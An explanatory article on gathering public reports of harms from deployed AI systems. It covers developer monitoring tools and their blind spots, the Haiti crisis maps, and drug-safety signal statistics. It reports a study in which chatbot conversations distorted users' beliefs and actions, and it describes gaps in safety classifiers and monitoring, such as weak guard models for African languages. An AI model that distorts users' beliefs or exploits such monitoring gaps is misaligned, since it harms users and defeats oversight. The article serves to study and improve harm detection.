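# Crowdsourced field reporting of harms from deployed AI systems

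## Field reports and the limits of developers' own monitoring

Crowdsourced field reporting collects accounts from the public of what goes wrong when people use AI systems or live with the decisions those systems produce. Regulators in aviation and medicine have long gathered similar reports from pilots, doctors and patients. Its purpose is to find harms that the companies behind the systems miss, some of which are very hard for a company to catch. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a message to a former partner, answer "perfect", send it, and regret it within the hour, but the company's log would end at "perfect". *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, found a group of about 50 cases much like this one, but only because people had gone back to the chat to complain.

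A field report is an account of a suspected AI failure or harm, sent by a person who encountered it in real use. That person may be a user or someone who never used the system, such as a loan applicant whom a bank's software rejected. The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use, such as a ministry, hospital or bank. Developer monitoring is whatever the developer does to watch its system after release.

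An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so. A flaw is any behaviour or condition of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or similar expectation, whether or not harm has followed. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) also count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The narrower sense is more useful for counting, because a total that mixes near misses with injuries doesn't show how often people get hurt.

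### How developers watch their systems

No company can read millions of conversations a day, and its users would not want it to, so developers use models to sort them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. The tool first extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, language and number of turns. It converts the topic description into a list of numbers, so that similar topics lie close together, and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm. A model then reads a sample from each group, writes a title and summary that leave out private details, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic used the tool to find and ban a network of automated accounts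 that was generating spam, a pattern that could not be seen in any single chat.

Clio's great advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance what it should look for, but its privacy rules can hide harms to small groups. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and it treats information as private if it could identify even a small group, such as the residents of a 100-person village. A fault that hurt thirty patients of one rural clinic would probably be filtered out, even if the transcripts showed it plainly.

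Classifiers, models that sort text into categories, require someone to specify the harm first. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once during a chat, each checking for one kind of policy violation. When one flags a violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or act against the account. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists similar tools in *Transparency & content moderation*: classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Trained staff then read what the software flags. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they can ban the user, and they notify the police when a conversation shows an imminent and credible risk to others.

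A single message often reveals too little, and OpenAI has extended its checks across conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes that a model writes about earlier worrying chats so that ChatGPT can take them into account later. In the company's own tests on hard cases of this kind, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. So far, the notes cover only those subjects.

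Both firms also employ people to investigate. Anthropic's threat team follows leads from its detection tools, partners and public sources, identifies who is behind the activity when it can, and bans the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

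Most of this monitoring looks for users who break the rules. A farmer who asks an honest question and gets a dangerous pesticide dose in reply has broken none, so a classifier that looks for violations is unlikely to flag the conversation. Feedback buttons let users report bad answers themselves, but people press them right after reading an answer, before they have acted on it. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions received more thumbs-up than the baseline, so the buttons would have been a poor way to find this harm.

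### Where the monitoring runs out

The regretted message shows that harm often happens after the conversation, which limits what developers can monitor. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's lead in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that they had adopted a distorted picture of reality in 0.048%. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds because the signs had to appear in the chat itself. At a hundred million conversations a day, the smaller share would come to 18,000. Field reports can miss harm too, because most of the people who had adopted a false belief still held it, and someone who does not feel harmed will not file a report. A relative might, which is one reason to accept reports from people other than the user.

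Other people are harmed by AI systems they never used, so developers have no conversations with them to log. Anthropic's threat team disrupted a network of fake dating apps, which it could find because the people running it used Claude. The intended victims didn't need Claude accounts, so Anthropic's records would not show what they lost. A developer's records also wouldn't show harm to a patient whose doctor relied on an AI summary, and neither the patient nor the apps' targets would have a feedback button to press.

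Developers of open-weight models publish the models' parameters so that anyone can run them on their own machines, and may therefore have no logs of their use. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this makes it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should span the whole supply chain. To illustrate the stakes, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A less dramatic and probably more common case is a clinic with a poor internet connection that runs a downloaded model offline, so the developer doesn't see the model's mistakes.

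When a product runs on another company's model, as when a bank's assistant sends each question to Claude or GPT, how much the model's developer can see depends on the contract. Clio's published results exclude business customers. Many of those customers had zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and replies and then deletes them. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began to keep the data for 30 days, on the grounds that serious attacks unfold over many sessions. Regulated industries objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the compromise the company announced in September, under which logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, automated systems scan them, and any flag goes to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention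 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI has been testing a rival design, which sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text.

These are sensible answers to a privacy problem, but they do little about field harms. Anthropic's version scans for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, but not for wrong advice to a benefits claimant. Its flags go to a deployer, who can read the conversation but cannot retrain the model.

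Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain in this way, and they compare this to aviation. By one estimate, American reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that others had already submitted. AI does not yet have nearly as many observers reporting incidents.

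Language is the last and best-measured gap. Low-resource languages, which have little training data and few safety tests, are often spoken in low-resource regions, which have little money, connectivity or institutional capacity. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models, specialised classifiers that mark requests as safe or unsafe, on prompts in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and isiZulu. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The test used equal numbers of generated safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would score around 50%. Large general-purpose models did better, but they often responded to unsafe requests with text too poor to help anyone rather than refusing.

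Part of the cause is the training data. Developers of guard models advertise wide coverage, up to 119 languages in one case, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that their multilingual data relies substantially on machine translation from English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark that draws on queries from 155 domain experts, reports that most guard models use fixed harm categories, which transfer poorly between cultures. However, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards in other languages tend to be only slightly weaker than in English, though it evaluated the models' own answers, not the classifiers that monitor them. Small guard models that Azime and colleagues trained on their new data rivalled models up to 30 times larger, so the gap looks fixable. Until developers fix it, classifiers will miss the most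 in places where there may be few other people checking.

### From single reports to evidence

One bad experience proves little about a system. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, set out what it takes to get from there to something an organisation can act on. Their definition has three parts:

1. People whom a particular system affects submit reports about specific experiences with it.
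2. Somebody aggregates those reports over time, in order to describe how the system behaves.
3. The result bears on action: there are patterns which, if they turn up in the reports, lead whoever runs the scheme to do something.

Several steps come between receiving a report and acting on it. Triage sorts reports by urgency, credibility and who should receive them. Verification checks whether the event happened and whether an AI system played the part claimed. Aggregating reports may then reveal a signal, a pattern strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove cause.

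By this standard most existing schemes fall short. Public incident databases collect news events about any AI system, so they reveal little about how a particular one behaves. Bug bounties, which pay people for finding faults, tend to settle each fault separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint scheme comes closer, but it is designed to handle individual cases. The bureau passes each complaint to the bank or lender concerned, which must respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has followed from the complaints taken together, although academics who analysed the complaint database found troubling trends in it.

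Informal reporting can work, as when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained online. But Dai and colleagues attribute that partly to luck, since the fault was funny, easy to demonstrate and affected nearly everyone. A formal channel is more likely to catch dull faults that affect few people. Like Clio, it is also open-ended. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that regulators can learn of new kinds of harm this way without listing them beforehand.

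Much depends on who runs the scheme, whom Dai and colleagues call the mechanism administrator. A first-party administrator operates the system, as when OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT. It knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also define the problem narrowly or ignore what it learns. A second-party administrator uses the system. In Dai and colleagues' example, a hospital network gathered clinicians' comments on an AI scribe, software that drafts consultation notes, and learned that the scribe tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The network could not rewrite the software, but it could tell the vendor and issue guidance to its own staff.

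A third-party administrator is usually a government body or a charity. It has almost no information beyond the reports and cannot change the AI system, so it relies on publicity or the courts. Funding is a persistent problem. Foundations pay for much of this work, and some projects have ended, including the UberCheats browser extension, an outside audit that once won praise.

### Why the number of reports misleads

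Suppose the channel exists and every report in it is true. The count still depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting rate

The number of reports about a system is the product of its exposure, harm rate and reporting rate. Exposure is the number of people who used the system or were subject to it. The harm rate is the share of those people who were harmed, and the reporting rate is the share of harms that anyone reports. Someone reading the reports can see only how many there are.

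An invented example shows how badly this can go. Two regions each have a million users of the same system.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| People harmed | 100 | 400 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 1% |
| Reports | 10 | 4 |

Region B is four times as dangerous as Region A and accounts for 80% of the harm, but only 29% of the reports. An office that opened an investigation at five reports would investigate Region A but not Region B. This is coverage bias, the distortion that arises when some places, languages or groups report far less than others. Knowing the exposure does not help here, because it is the same in both regions. Region B would have to report 2.5% of its harms to match Region A's number of reports.

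The difference in reporting rates is plausible. Dai and colleagues cite studies of existing reporting systems in which groups report at different rates, as well as statistical methods that try to estimate or correct for the variation. One of their earlier methods, for detecting unfair treatment, assumes a limit on how far the rates can differ, and that limit has to be about right. With the numbers above, an analyst who allowed for at most a twofold difference would conclude that Region B's harm rate was no more than 0.8 times Region A's, when it is actually 4 times Region A's.

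Very low reporting rates can also leave a harm unreported. If people in Region B reported one harm in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of reports from the 400 people harmed would be 0.4. Assuming that people report independently, there would be about a two-in-three chance of no report at all.

An office could survey people directly, and should for common harms, but the cost rises quickly for rare ones. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen users in each region would reach, on average, four people who had been harmed in Region B and one in Region A, too few to say with any confidence which region had the higher rate of harm.

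## Crisis maps in Kenya and Haiti

People who collect field reports rarely learn how much harm the reports missed, because there is seldom another record to compare them with. The earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010 is an exception. Volunteers put calls for help from Port-au-Prince, the capital, on a public map, while experts graded the damage to buildings visible in aerial photographs of the city, so researchers could compare the two. The reports concerned collapsed houses and water shortages, but the people handling them had the same trouble with language, checking and triage that a scheme for reporting AI harms would have.

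### How the maps worked

A disputed presidential election in Kenya in December 2007 set off violence that killed more than a thousand people, and the government banned live news broadcasts. Ory Okolloh, a Kenyan lawyer and blogger, asked online for help mapping the attacks. Within days, a few programmers had built Ushahidi (Swahili for "testimony"), a website that took reports from the public and showed them on a map. They made the software free to copy, and groups in other countries began running their own maps.

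In Haiti, the difficulty was getting information from residents to rescuers. The United States Institute of Peace, in *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010), put the death toll above 230,000 and found that foreign relief teams had a system for sharing information with each other but no good way to take in what Haitians knew. Most phone towers still worked, as Meier and Munro (2010) recount, but the existing emergency reporting had failed. Volunteers set up a replacement, Mission 4636, in 48 hours. It worked like this:

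1. A person in Haiti sent a free text message to the number 4636, which radio stations publicised. The organisers first asked for "need and location". According to ASIS International's *Web 2.0 Helps in Disaster* (2010), they soon changed this to "need and address", since tracing a phone through the towers was unreliable.
2. A volunteer who read Haitian Kreyòl saw the message in a web form and translated it into English.
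3. The volunteer picked a category, such as a medical emergency or a food shortage.
4. If the message named a recognisable place, the volunteer clicked on it on a map, which supplied the coordinates.
5. The system sent the finished report to responders over a private feed. The US military, which handled most of the emergencies, had told the volunteers what it could act on, including requests for water, urgent medical cases, supplies for clinics, and children on their own.

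Half of the messages went through all of this in under five minutes. At first, about 2,000 volunteers in at least 49 countries did the work. Most of the volunteers were Haitians living abroad. Paid workers in the Haitian town of Mirebalais later took over. Paying for everything would have cost $200,000 to $300,000.

The Kreyòl speakers' knowledge of the country helped a great deal. A separate group, mostly students at Tufts University near Boston, ran the public Ushahidi map and couldn't read Kreyòl. Working from translations, they took a median of more than four hours to place a message, with about the same accuracy as the Kreyòl speakers. Locations were most accurate when the students corrected what the Kreyòl speakers had already mapped. The organizers of a reporting scheme for a low-resource language would do well to hire people who speak it and have someone else check their work.

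The form caused some errors. Volunteers kept using a category meant for aid that had already arrived for requests for food. They were much more consistent on emergencies. When several volunteers handled the same message, they agreed on the emergency category in 94% of comparisons, excluding the misused category and the catch-all "other".

### Eighty thousand messages, or 3,596

Accounts of the project give very different totals because they count different things.

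| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 80,000 | Text messages that Mission 4636 processed |
| 45,000 | Relevant reports, without duplicates, that it sent to responders |
| 3,596 | Actionable reports on the public Ushahidi map by the end of March 2010 |
| 1,645 | Mapped reports inside a square of about 9 by 9 km in Port-au-Prince |

The 3,596 reports on the public map drew on emails, web reports, social media and news as well as texts, so they were not simply a selection from the 45,000 that responders received privately. The Tufts group processed and published about 3,000 of the 80,000 texts. The map held about 8% as many reports as responders received, so anyone judging the scale of need from the map alone would have greatly underestimated it.

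Triage also changed what the map showed. ASIS International reported that within days of the earthquake, the project was receiving so many reports that it set aside requests for food and water to focus on severe illness and people under rubble. A drop in food requests on the map that week could have meant that people had been fed or that volunteers had stopped adding the requests.

The public map also reduced the senders' privacy. Mission 4636 had kept the messages off the web because they contained names and other personal details. Ushahidi withheld the phone numbers but published the texts. Patrick Meier of Ushahidi maintains on his blog, iRevolutions, that the person responsible for Mission 4636 agreed to this in writing, after two lawyers had advised that senders had given implied consent. Someone texting for a doctor is unlikely to have known they were consenting to publication. The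 same question of consent arises when a patient reports a chatbot's bad medical advice, and it is easier to settle before the first report comes in.

### Checking reports in a hurry

In 2008 the Ushahidi team checked what it could with local organisations in Kenya. In Haiti the mappers did not have time to do that for every report, so they included doubtful reports and labelled them "not verified". Columbia Journalism Review's *The Challenge of Verifying Crowdsourced Information* (2010) describes how Jaroslav Valuch, who managed the project, and his colleagues checked reports. For a post on Twitter, they checked whether people in Haiti followed the account, whether trusted sources had repeated the post, and whether the user had switched on location data. They often phoned the senders of text messages. They also plotted unconfirmed reports together and looked for places where different sources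 described similar things.

This last method is powerful only when the sources are independent. Suppose a volunteer gives a claimed event a 10% chance of having happened, and a message reporting it is five times as likely to arrive if it happened as if it did not. One message raises the chance to 36%. A second message from a separate witness raises it to 74%, but a second message copied from the first leaves it at 36%, and the two cases look the same on a map.

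*Can Ushahidi Rely on Crowdsourced Verifications?* (Ford, 2011) describes two false reports that followed the 2010 Chilean earthquake. Both reports, sent a few hours apart through Ushahidi and Twitter, were of an English-speaking foreigner trapped at an address in Santiago. The Twitter user was impersonating a journalist. The police went out twice before they established that the earthquake had not affected the area and that the couple living at the address were well.

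Ford, who worked for Ushahidi as a researcher, also found that the label "unverified" covered both reports the team thought were false and reports that merely lacked detail, which responders would want to treat very differently. Only a map's administrators could mark a report as verified, so responders who had never heard of the administrators had little reason to trust the label. Ford suggested giving responders the context of each report and letting them judge.

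Another approach is to judge sources by their record. Developers connected with Ushahidi built SwiftRiver, software that sorts incoming material partly by how reliable its users have found each source to be. It suits a newsroom that hears from the same people every week. Ford pointed out that such rankings often fail for people who have not used these tools before, and in a disaster that could be nearly everyone. The most urgent message may come from a first-time sender, who has no record and may never build one.

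For Kenya's 2010 constitutional referendum, Ushahidi and its partners set up a map called Uchaguzi ("elections") that took reports from trained observers as well as the public. According to the Knight Foundation's *Uchaguzi* (2012), CRECO, a consortium of Kenyan civic groups, had 550 election monitors in the field. The monitors used checklists and code cards, while the public wrote freely, and the plan was to use the monitors' reports to check the public's. The team made more than 1,500 reports from more than 2,500 messages sent by monitors, the public and a partner organisation. Of those reports, 149 led to action, mostly through CRECO, which had contacts at the electoral commission.

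That is about one report in ten, and checking was only part of the reason. The Knight Foundation found that volunteers were unsure which messages were actionable or which should come first, because the partners had not agreed on this beforehand. Many reports may have needed no response. The foundation recommended a small team to validate and follow up urgent messages. It also found that some communities the map was meant to serve could not open it or did not know how to use it. Participants in a similar project in Tanzania proposed printing the maps.

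### What responders did with the reports

Several accounts from 2010 describe the Haiti map as useful to responders. The United States Institute of Peace wrote that responders soon began using the reports to decide where to send help. The Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the map helped the US Marines find people in need, especially outside the capital. According to ASIS International, Meier and other volunteers were surprised to learn that organisations including the Red Cross and US government agencies relied on the map as a main source of information.

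These accounts don't show how much of the help came through the map. Responders were already getting the same texts over the private feed, so aid arriving after a text doesn't show that anyone had looked at the website. In one case, a clinic's need for diesel appeared on the map. An emergency manager phoned a volunteer to check that the need was genuine, then passed it to an adviser at the US federal emergency agency, who would contact the State Department. The map entry may have prompted the phone call, but the rest happened through people who already knew whom to contact.

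The texts did some good. In Diquini, a badly hit district that was barely reachable by road from the capital's main aid base, residents texted from three numbers at about the same time to say that no aid had come. The World Food Programme brought supplies and found around 2,500 people there. The volunteers' work contributed little to search and rescue. As far as the organisers could observe, its most common result was getting aid to people outside the capital whom the large agencies had not yet reached.

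*Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project* (Morrow, Mock and colleagues, 2011) examined the first two weeks, from 12 to 26 January, to establish how widely organisations had used the map and whether it met real needs. Meier, who recommends the evaluation to critics of the project, calls its findings mixed. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* reported that people well placed to use the maps did not always know about them or find them useful. The CDAC Network's *Media, Information Systems and Communities* (2011) reported that aid organisations were often open to the new tools but nervous about crowdsourcing.

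After the earthquake, the mappers accepted this point and worked with aid groups on the kind of data those groups needed. Ushahidi also helped found the Standby Task Force, a group of trained volunteers who can start work as soon as a crisis begins. In January 2010, however, the mappers had to find their users as they went along.

### The dispute over texts and damaged buildings

*Relationship between the spatial distribution of SMS messages reporting needs* (Corbane, Lemoine and Kauffmann, 2012) tested whether the messages, taken together, showed where the damage was worst. It used a survey in which more than 600 experts graded buildings in aerial photographs from 1 (no visible damage) to 5 (destroyed). The study area, a square of Port-au-Prince, contained the 1,645 mapped reports and 161,281 buildings, of which 33,796 were in grades 4 and 5, beyond repair. The grades from the photographs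 matched those of surveyors on the ground for 61% of 6,492 buildings on the full scale, and for 73% when the researchers merged the lower grades.

To compare the patterns, they used the cross K-function, which measures whether points of one kind gather around points of another. Draw a circle of radius r around each report, count the badly damaged buildings inside, and take the average. Then divide by the overall density of such buildings:

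K(r) = (average number of damaged buildings within distance r of a report) ÷ (damaged buildings per square kilometre)

If the two patterns are unrelated, K(r) is close to πr², the area of the circle. Here the density was about 417 damaged buildings per square kilometre, and a circle of radius 2 km covers 12.6 square kilometres, so unrelated patterns would give an average of about 5,240 buildings, ignoring the edges of the map. Corbane and colleagues rescaled the result as L(r) = √(K(r)/π) − r, which is zero for unrelated patterns and positive for attraction. A hypothetical average of 6,500 buildings would give 0.23 km, indicating attraction. They compared the observed values with those from simulations of unrelated patterns, and counted a result as significant if it fell outside the range that covered 90% of the simulations.

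They found strong attraction between reports and badly damaged buildings, but only at distances between about 1 and 3.5 km. There was no significant link within a kilometre. The researchers suggested that people may have moved to safety before texting, and reports were sparse compared with ruined buildings. There was also a weaker but significant attraction between reports and undamaged buildings over the same distances.

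They then built a model that estimated the density of ruined buildings from the locations of reports, and its map looked much like the real one. But they had fitted the model to a sample of the same damage it was meant to predict, and its estimated values fell outside the range in which such a model is mathematically valid. The model also left some of the spatial pattern unexplained. They suggested investigating building density as one possible influence, and said that other disasters would need similar studies.

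Meier made a bolder claim in iRevolutions' *How Crowdsourced Data Can Predict Crisis Impact* (2010), writing that, according to early results, texts could "predict, with surprisingly high accuracy and statistical significance" where buildings had suffered damage and how badly. One reader wondered whether the finding only meant that places with more buildings have both more people and more damaged buildings.

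Ball, Klingner and Lum, statisticians working with Benetech, an American non-profit that analyses human rights data, made the same objection with numbers in *Crowdsourced data is not a substitute for real statistics*. They reported that once Lum accounted for how many buildings had stood in each place before the earthquake, the texts added little or nothing to a prediction of where the damaged buildings were. If anything, after that adjustment, places with more texts had slightly less damage. Most of the messages had asked for food, water or medical help, and Ball and colleagues also suspected that people had walked away from the ruins before texting, perhaps towards places that were handing out aid.

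The correlation between texts and damage can change sign when the number of buildings is held fixed. In a made-up example, a large district has 10,000 buildings, 2,000 of them in ruins, and its residents send 100 texts. A small district has 2,000 buildings, 800 of them in ruins, and its residents send 10 texts. The district that sends more texts does have more ruins, but a plain map of buildings would have suggested that too. Per thousand buildings, the large district has more texts than the small one (10 versus 5) but fewer ruins (200 versus 400). Benetech's *Issues with Crowdsourced Data Part 2* compares the overall correlation between texts and damage to the one between children's shoe size and reading ability, which arises because older children have bigger feet and read better.

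Meier replied in iRevolutions' *An Open Letter to the Good People at Benetech*. He conceded that a detailed map of buildings would be a better guide than texts, but his best point was that such maps were uncommon and that Haiti's had been slow and expensive to make. He added that Corbane and colleagues had not told anyone to prefer texts to building data. He also objected that Lum had used a simple model that ignored spatial structure, and that a more elaborate Tobit model gave a positive relation. He thought Benetech should have submitted its findings to a journal.

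Lum answered that she had first replicated the original spatial analysis, and that her own work involved no new method that would merit a journal article. She added that Tobit models are for continuous quantities, whereas these data were counts. Her colleague Megan Price asked Meier for a reference to Tobit models used on data of this kind. He referred her to the European researchers and ended the discussion.

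Benetech has the stronger case on the main question. Texts and undamaged buildings would be linked if both followed the built-up area, and Corbane and colleagues had found such a link themselves. Their test compared the data with patterns spread evenly over the square, but buildings in a city are not spread evenly. Lum's finding of a negative relation is less certain. She had to guess the boundaries of the study area to reconstruct the data, which gave her 1,651 texts and 33,153 damaged buildings. Her model also treated neighbouring places as independent when they tend to resemble each other, which usually makes a weak result look more certain than it is. After accounting for buildings, the true relation may well be close to zero.

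Meier's practical point still holds in a narrower form: where nobody has a map of buildings, texts could give a rough idea of which parts of a city need a closer look. One of Corbane's co-authors, commenting on Meier's 2010 post, described the aim similarly, as finding out whether texts could have helped to organise the damage survey. But a pattern that appears only beyond a kilometre is too coarse for a rescue team. The data also came late, since the text service opened four days after the earthquake and Google took its aerial photographs two days later. A reader from MapAction, a charity that makes maps for relief workers, commented under the same post that such data would have to arrive within about 48 hours to be useful.

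### Leads and measurements

Ball and colleagues called the system "extremely effective" for requests for help. They objected to using the same texts to find patterns, which requires very different things of a message.

A report used as a lead only has to be true and reach someone who can act on it. It didn't matter whether the three people who texted from Diquini were typical of Haitians, because the next step was to go there. If a nurse reports that a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, an engineer can ask the chatbot the same question and may be able to fix the fault without knowing how many other clinics have seen it.

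Reports can measure harm only if they also represent the harms nobody reported. Ranking districts by number of texts, or AI products by number of complaints, assumes that unreported harms are distributed in the same way as reported ones. Benetech's *More on Using Crowdsourced Data to Find Big Picture Patterns (Take 3)* describes a hypothetical relief officer, Captain Lopez, who does well when she reads texts alongside satellite images, helicopter surveys and her own teams' reports. In another version, her superior refuses her a helicopter because the map of texts is cheaper and supposedly predicts damage. Her team misses the worst area, and the true extent of the damage takes six more hours to become clear.

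The worst-hit area could easily send the fewest reports. Ball and colleagues found heavy damage but very few texts in Saint Antoine, a neighbourhood east of the National Palace. A phone tower may have failed, or people may not have heard of the number, or may have lost their phones or died. In Haiti, 67% of women owned a phone, against 83% of men, so women's needs were less likely to be reported. Each of these factors lowers the reporting rate without lowering the harm. Benetech gives the example of a similar map for the 2011 tsunami in Japan, on which the towns hit hardest would have been nearly blank.

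Reports of violence, which Ushahidi first mapped, are even more distorted than reports of earthquake damage, because armed men often try to stop people from reporting. Benetech therefore expects texts to show where people have phones beyond the attackers' reach, with many reports of one public clash and none of killings in a remote village. Older human rights records provide good evidence of this kind of distortion. In a comment under Meier's open letter, Patrick Ball of Benetech described six regions of Guatemala where indigenous people were killed at five to eight times the rate of non-indigenous people during the civil war. Yet people had reported violence against the non-indigenous group more often and in more detail.

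His team could show this because it had several lists of victims and could use the overlap between them to estimate how many people were on none. In the simplest case, there are two lists. Suppose one organisation records 200 cases, another records 150, and 50 cases are on both. The second organisation found a quarter of the first one's cases, so its 150 cases are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 600. The two lists together name only 300 people, so about 300 are missing from both.

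This method assumes that the lists are independent. If people who speak to one organisation are also more likely to speak to the other, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. To deal with this, Ball's team used more lists and more complicated models, and checked the results against surveys where it could. The same calculation could be tried on AI harms if, say, a hospital and a consumer group separately collected reports about the same system. It would still miss people who had no chance of being on either list.

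Planning can also reduce gaps in reporting. *The 3 Vs Crowdsourcing Framework for Elections* (Sambuli, Crandall and colleagues, 2013), a guide from the Nairobi research group iHub, advises organisers to consider a country's political freedom, the risks to those who report and the make-up of its population before deciding whether to crowdsource. Kenya's election maps also offer an easy way to tell a calm district from one that is sending no reports. In the 2013 general election, when the electoral commission's electronic systems failed and officials went back to counting by hand, Uchaguzi's volunteers collected reports of violence and voting problems but also, according to Wamda's *Kenya's Elections #TechFail* (2013), reports that all was peaceful. A report of calm at least shows that phones work in the district and that somebody there knows the number. Monitors assigned to specific places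 are better still, because organisers know exactly where to send someone when a check-in is missed.

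## Drug-safety reporting and the Uganda trial

Medicines regulators have collected reports of suspected harm from doctors, and later from patients, for about sixty years, and researchers have measured how much this reporting misses. The practice grew out of the thalidomide disaster. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. The drug left more than 10,000 babies with missing or malformed limbs. Late in 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, separately connected the injuries to the drug. Other doctors had each seen one or two affected babies, but few countries had an office that could have combined their reports.

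Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization (WHO) began pooling national drug-safety reports in 1968. More than 150 countries now contribute to its database, VigiBase, as Sabblah, Seaneke and colleagues (2022) describe in *Evaluation of pharmacovigilance systems for reporting medication errors in Africa*.

Regulators need these reports because clinical trials are too small to catch rare reactions. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no case will occur in a trial of 3,000 people. The same arithmetic applies to the tests that developers run on an AI system before release.

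### What happens to a report

A valid report needs only four things: a patient, a suspected medicine, a reaction and a reporter. The requirements are deliberately minimal so that a nurse who only suspects a medicine will still report it. Judging whether the medicine caused the reaction takes much more information, above all dates, since a rash that began before the first tablet must have another cause. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, reviewed studies of report quality and found wide variation. In Brazil, 4.4% of 999 reports were complete enough to assess cause, while some studies in Sweden, the Netherlands, Norway and India rated between half and nearly all reports as well documented. The studies measured quality differently, and one widely used completeness score does not penalize a report in which the patient started the medicine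 after the reaction.

The next step is to find duplicates, since a doctor, a hospital pharmacist and the manufacturer may all report the same patient's reaction. VigiBase uses an algorithm called vigiMatch, which compares reports in pairs and scores each pair with a statistical model. Smaller projects often compare only a few fields, such as age, sex, medicine and reaction. This is quick, but it may merge the reports of two 35-year-old women who had the same rash after taking the same medicine.

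Experts then assess whether a medicine caused the reaction. Under the system that the WHO and its Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden devised, they consider the timing, other possible explanations, whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the medicine, and whether it came back if the patient took it again. They place the case in one of six categories, of which "certain" is the strongest, but few cases reach it. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, examined reports from a district in Ghana. The national experts had attributed almost 90% of the reactions to a medicine, but they were certain of only 20%.

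Even a case judged certain shows only that the medicine can cause the reaction, not how often it does. To learn how often, regulators look for signals across many reports and then follow up with a comparative study, for example of the health records of people who took the medicine and people who did not.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Forty reports of a reaction may mean trouble, or only that millions of people take the medicine. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, likened the search for signals to looking for a needle in a haystack, and worked out a statistical method on Britain's Yellow Card reports. Their ratio compares a medicine's reports with everybody else's, so it can be calculated without knowing how many people took anything:

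PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the medicine that mention the reaction, and b is the number that do not; c and d are the same two counts for all other medicines. A PRR of 1 means the reaction appears in the same share of reports for this medicine as for the others.

The usual thresholds for a signal are a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* (2026) still uses these thresholds, along with a correction for the number of comparisons, because checking thousands of pairs of medicines and reactions will produce some false alarms. The European Medicines Agency has instead required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that lies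 wholly above 1.

The method could be applied to AI. Suppose an office has received 4,000 field reports about chatbots, 400 of them on model X.

| | Wrong medicine dose | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
| All other models | c = 120 | d = 3,480 | 3,600 |

Wrong doses make up 10% of the reports on X and 3.3% of the reports on other models, so the PRR is 3.0. If X were like the rest, the office would expect 16 dose reports on it, not 40. The chi-squared value, with N for the total number of reports, is

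χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)] = 4,000 × 96,000² / (400 × 3,600 × 160 × 3,840) ≈ 42

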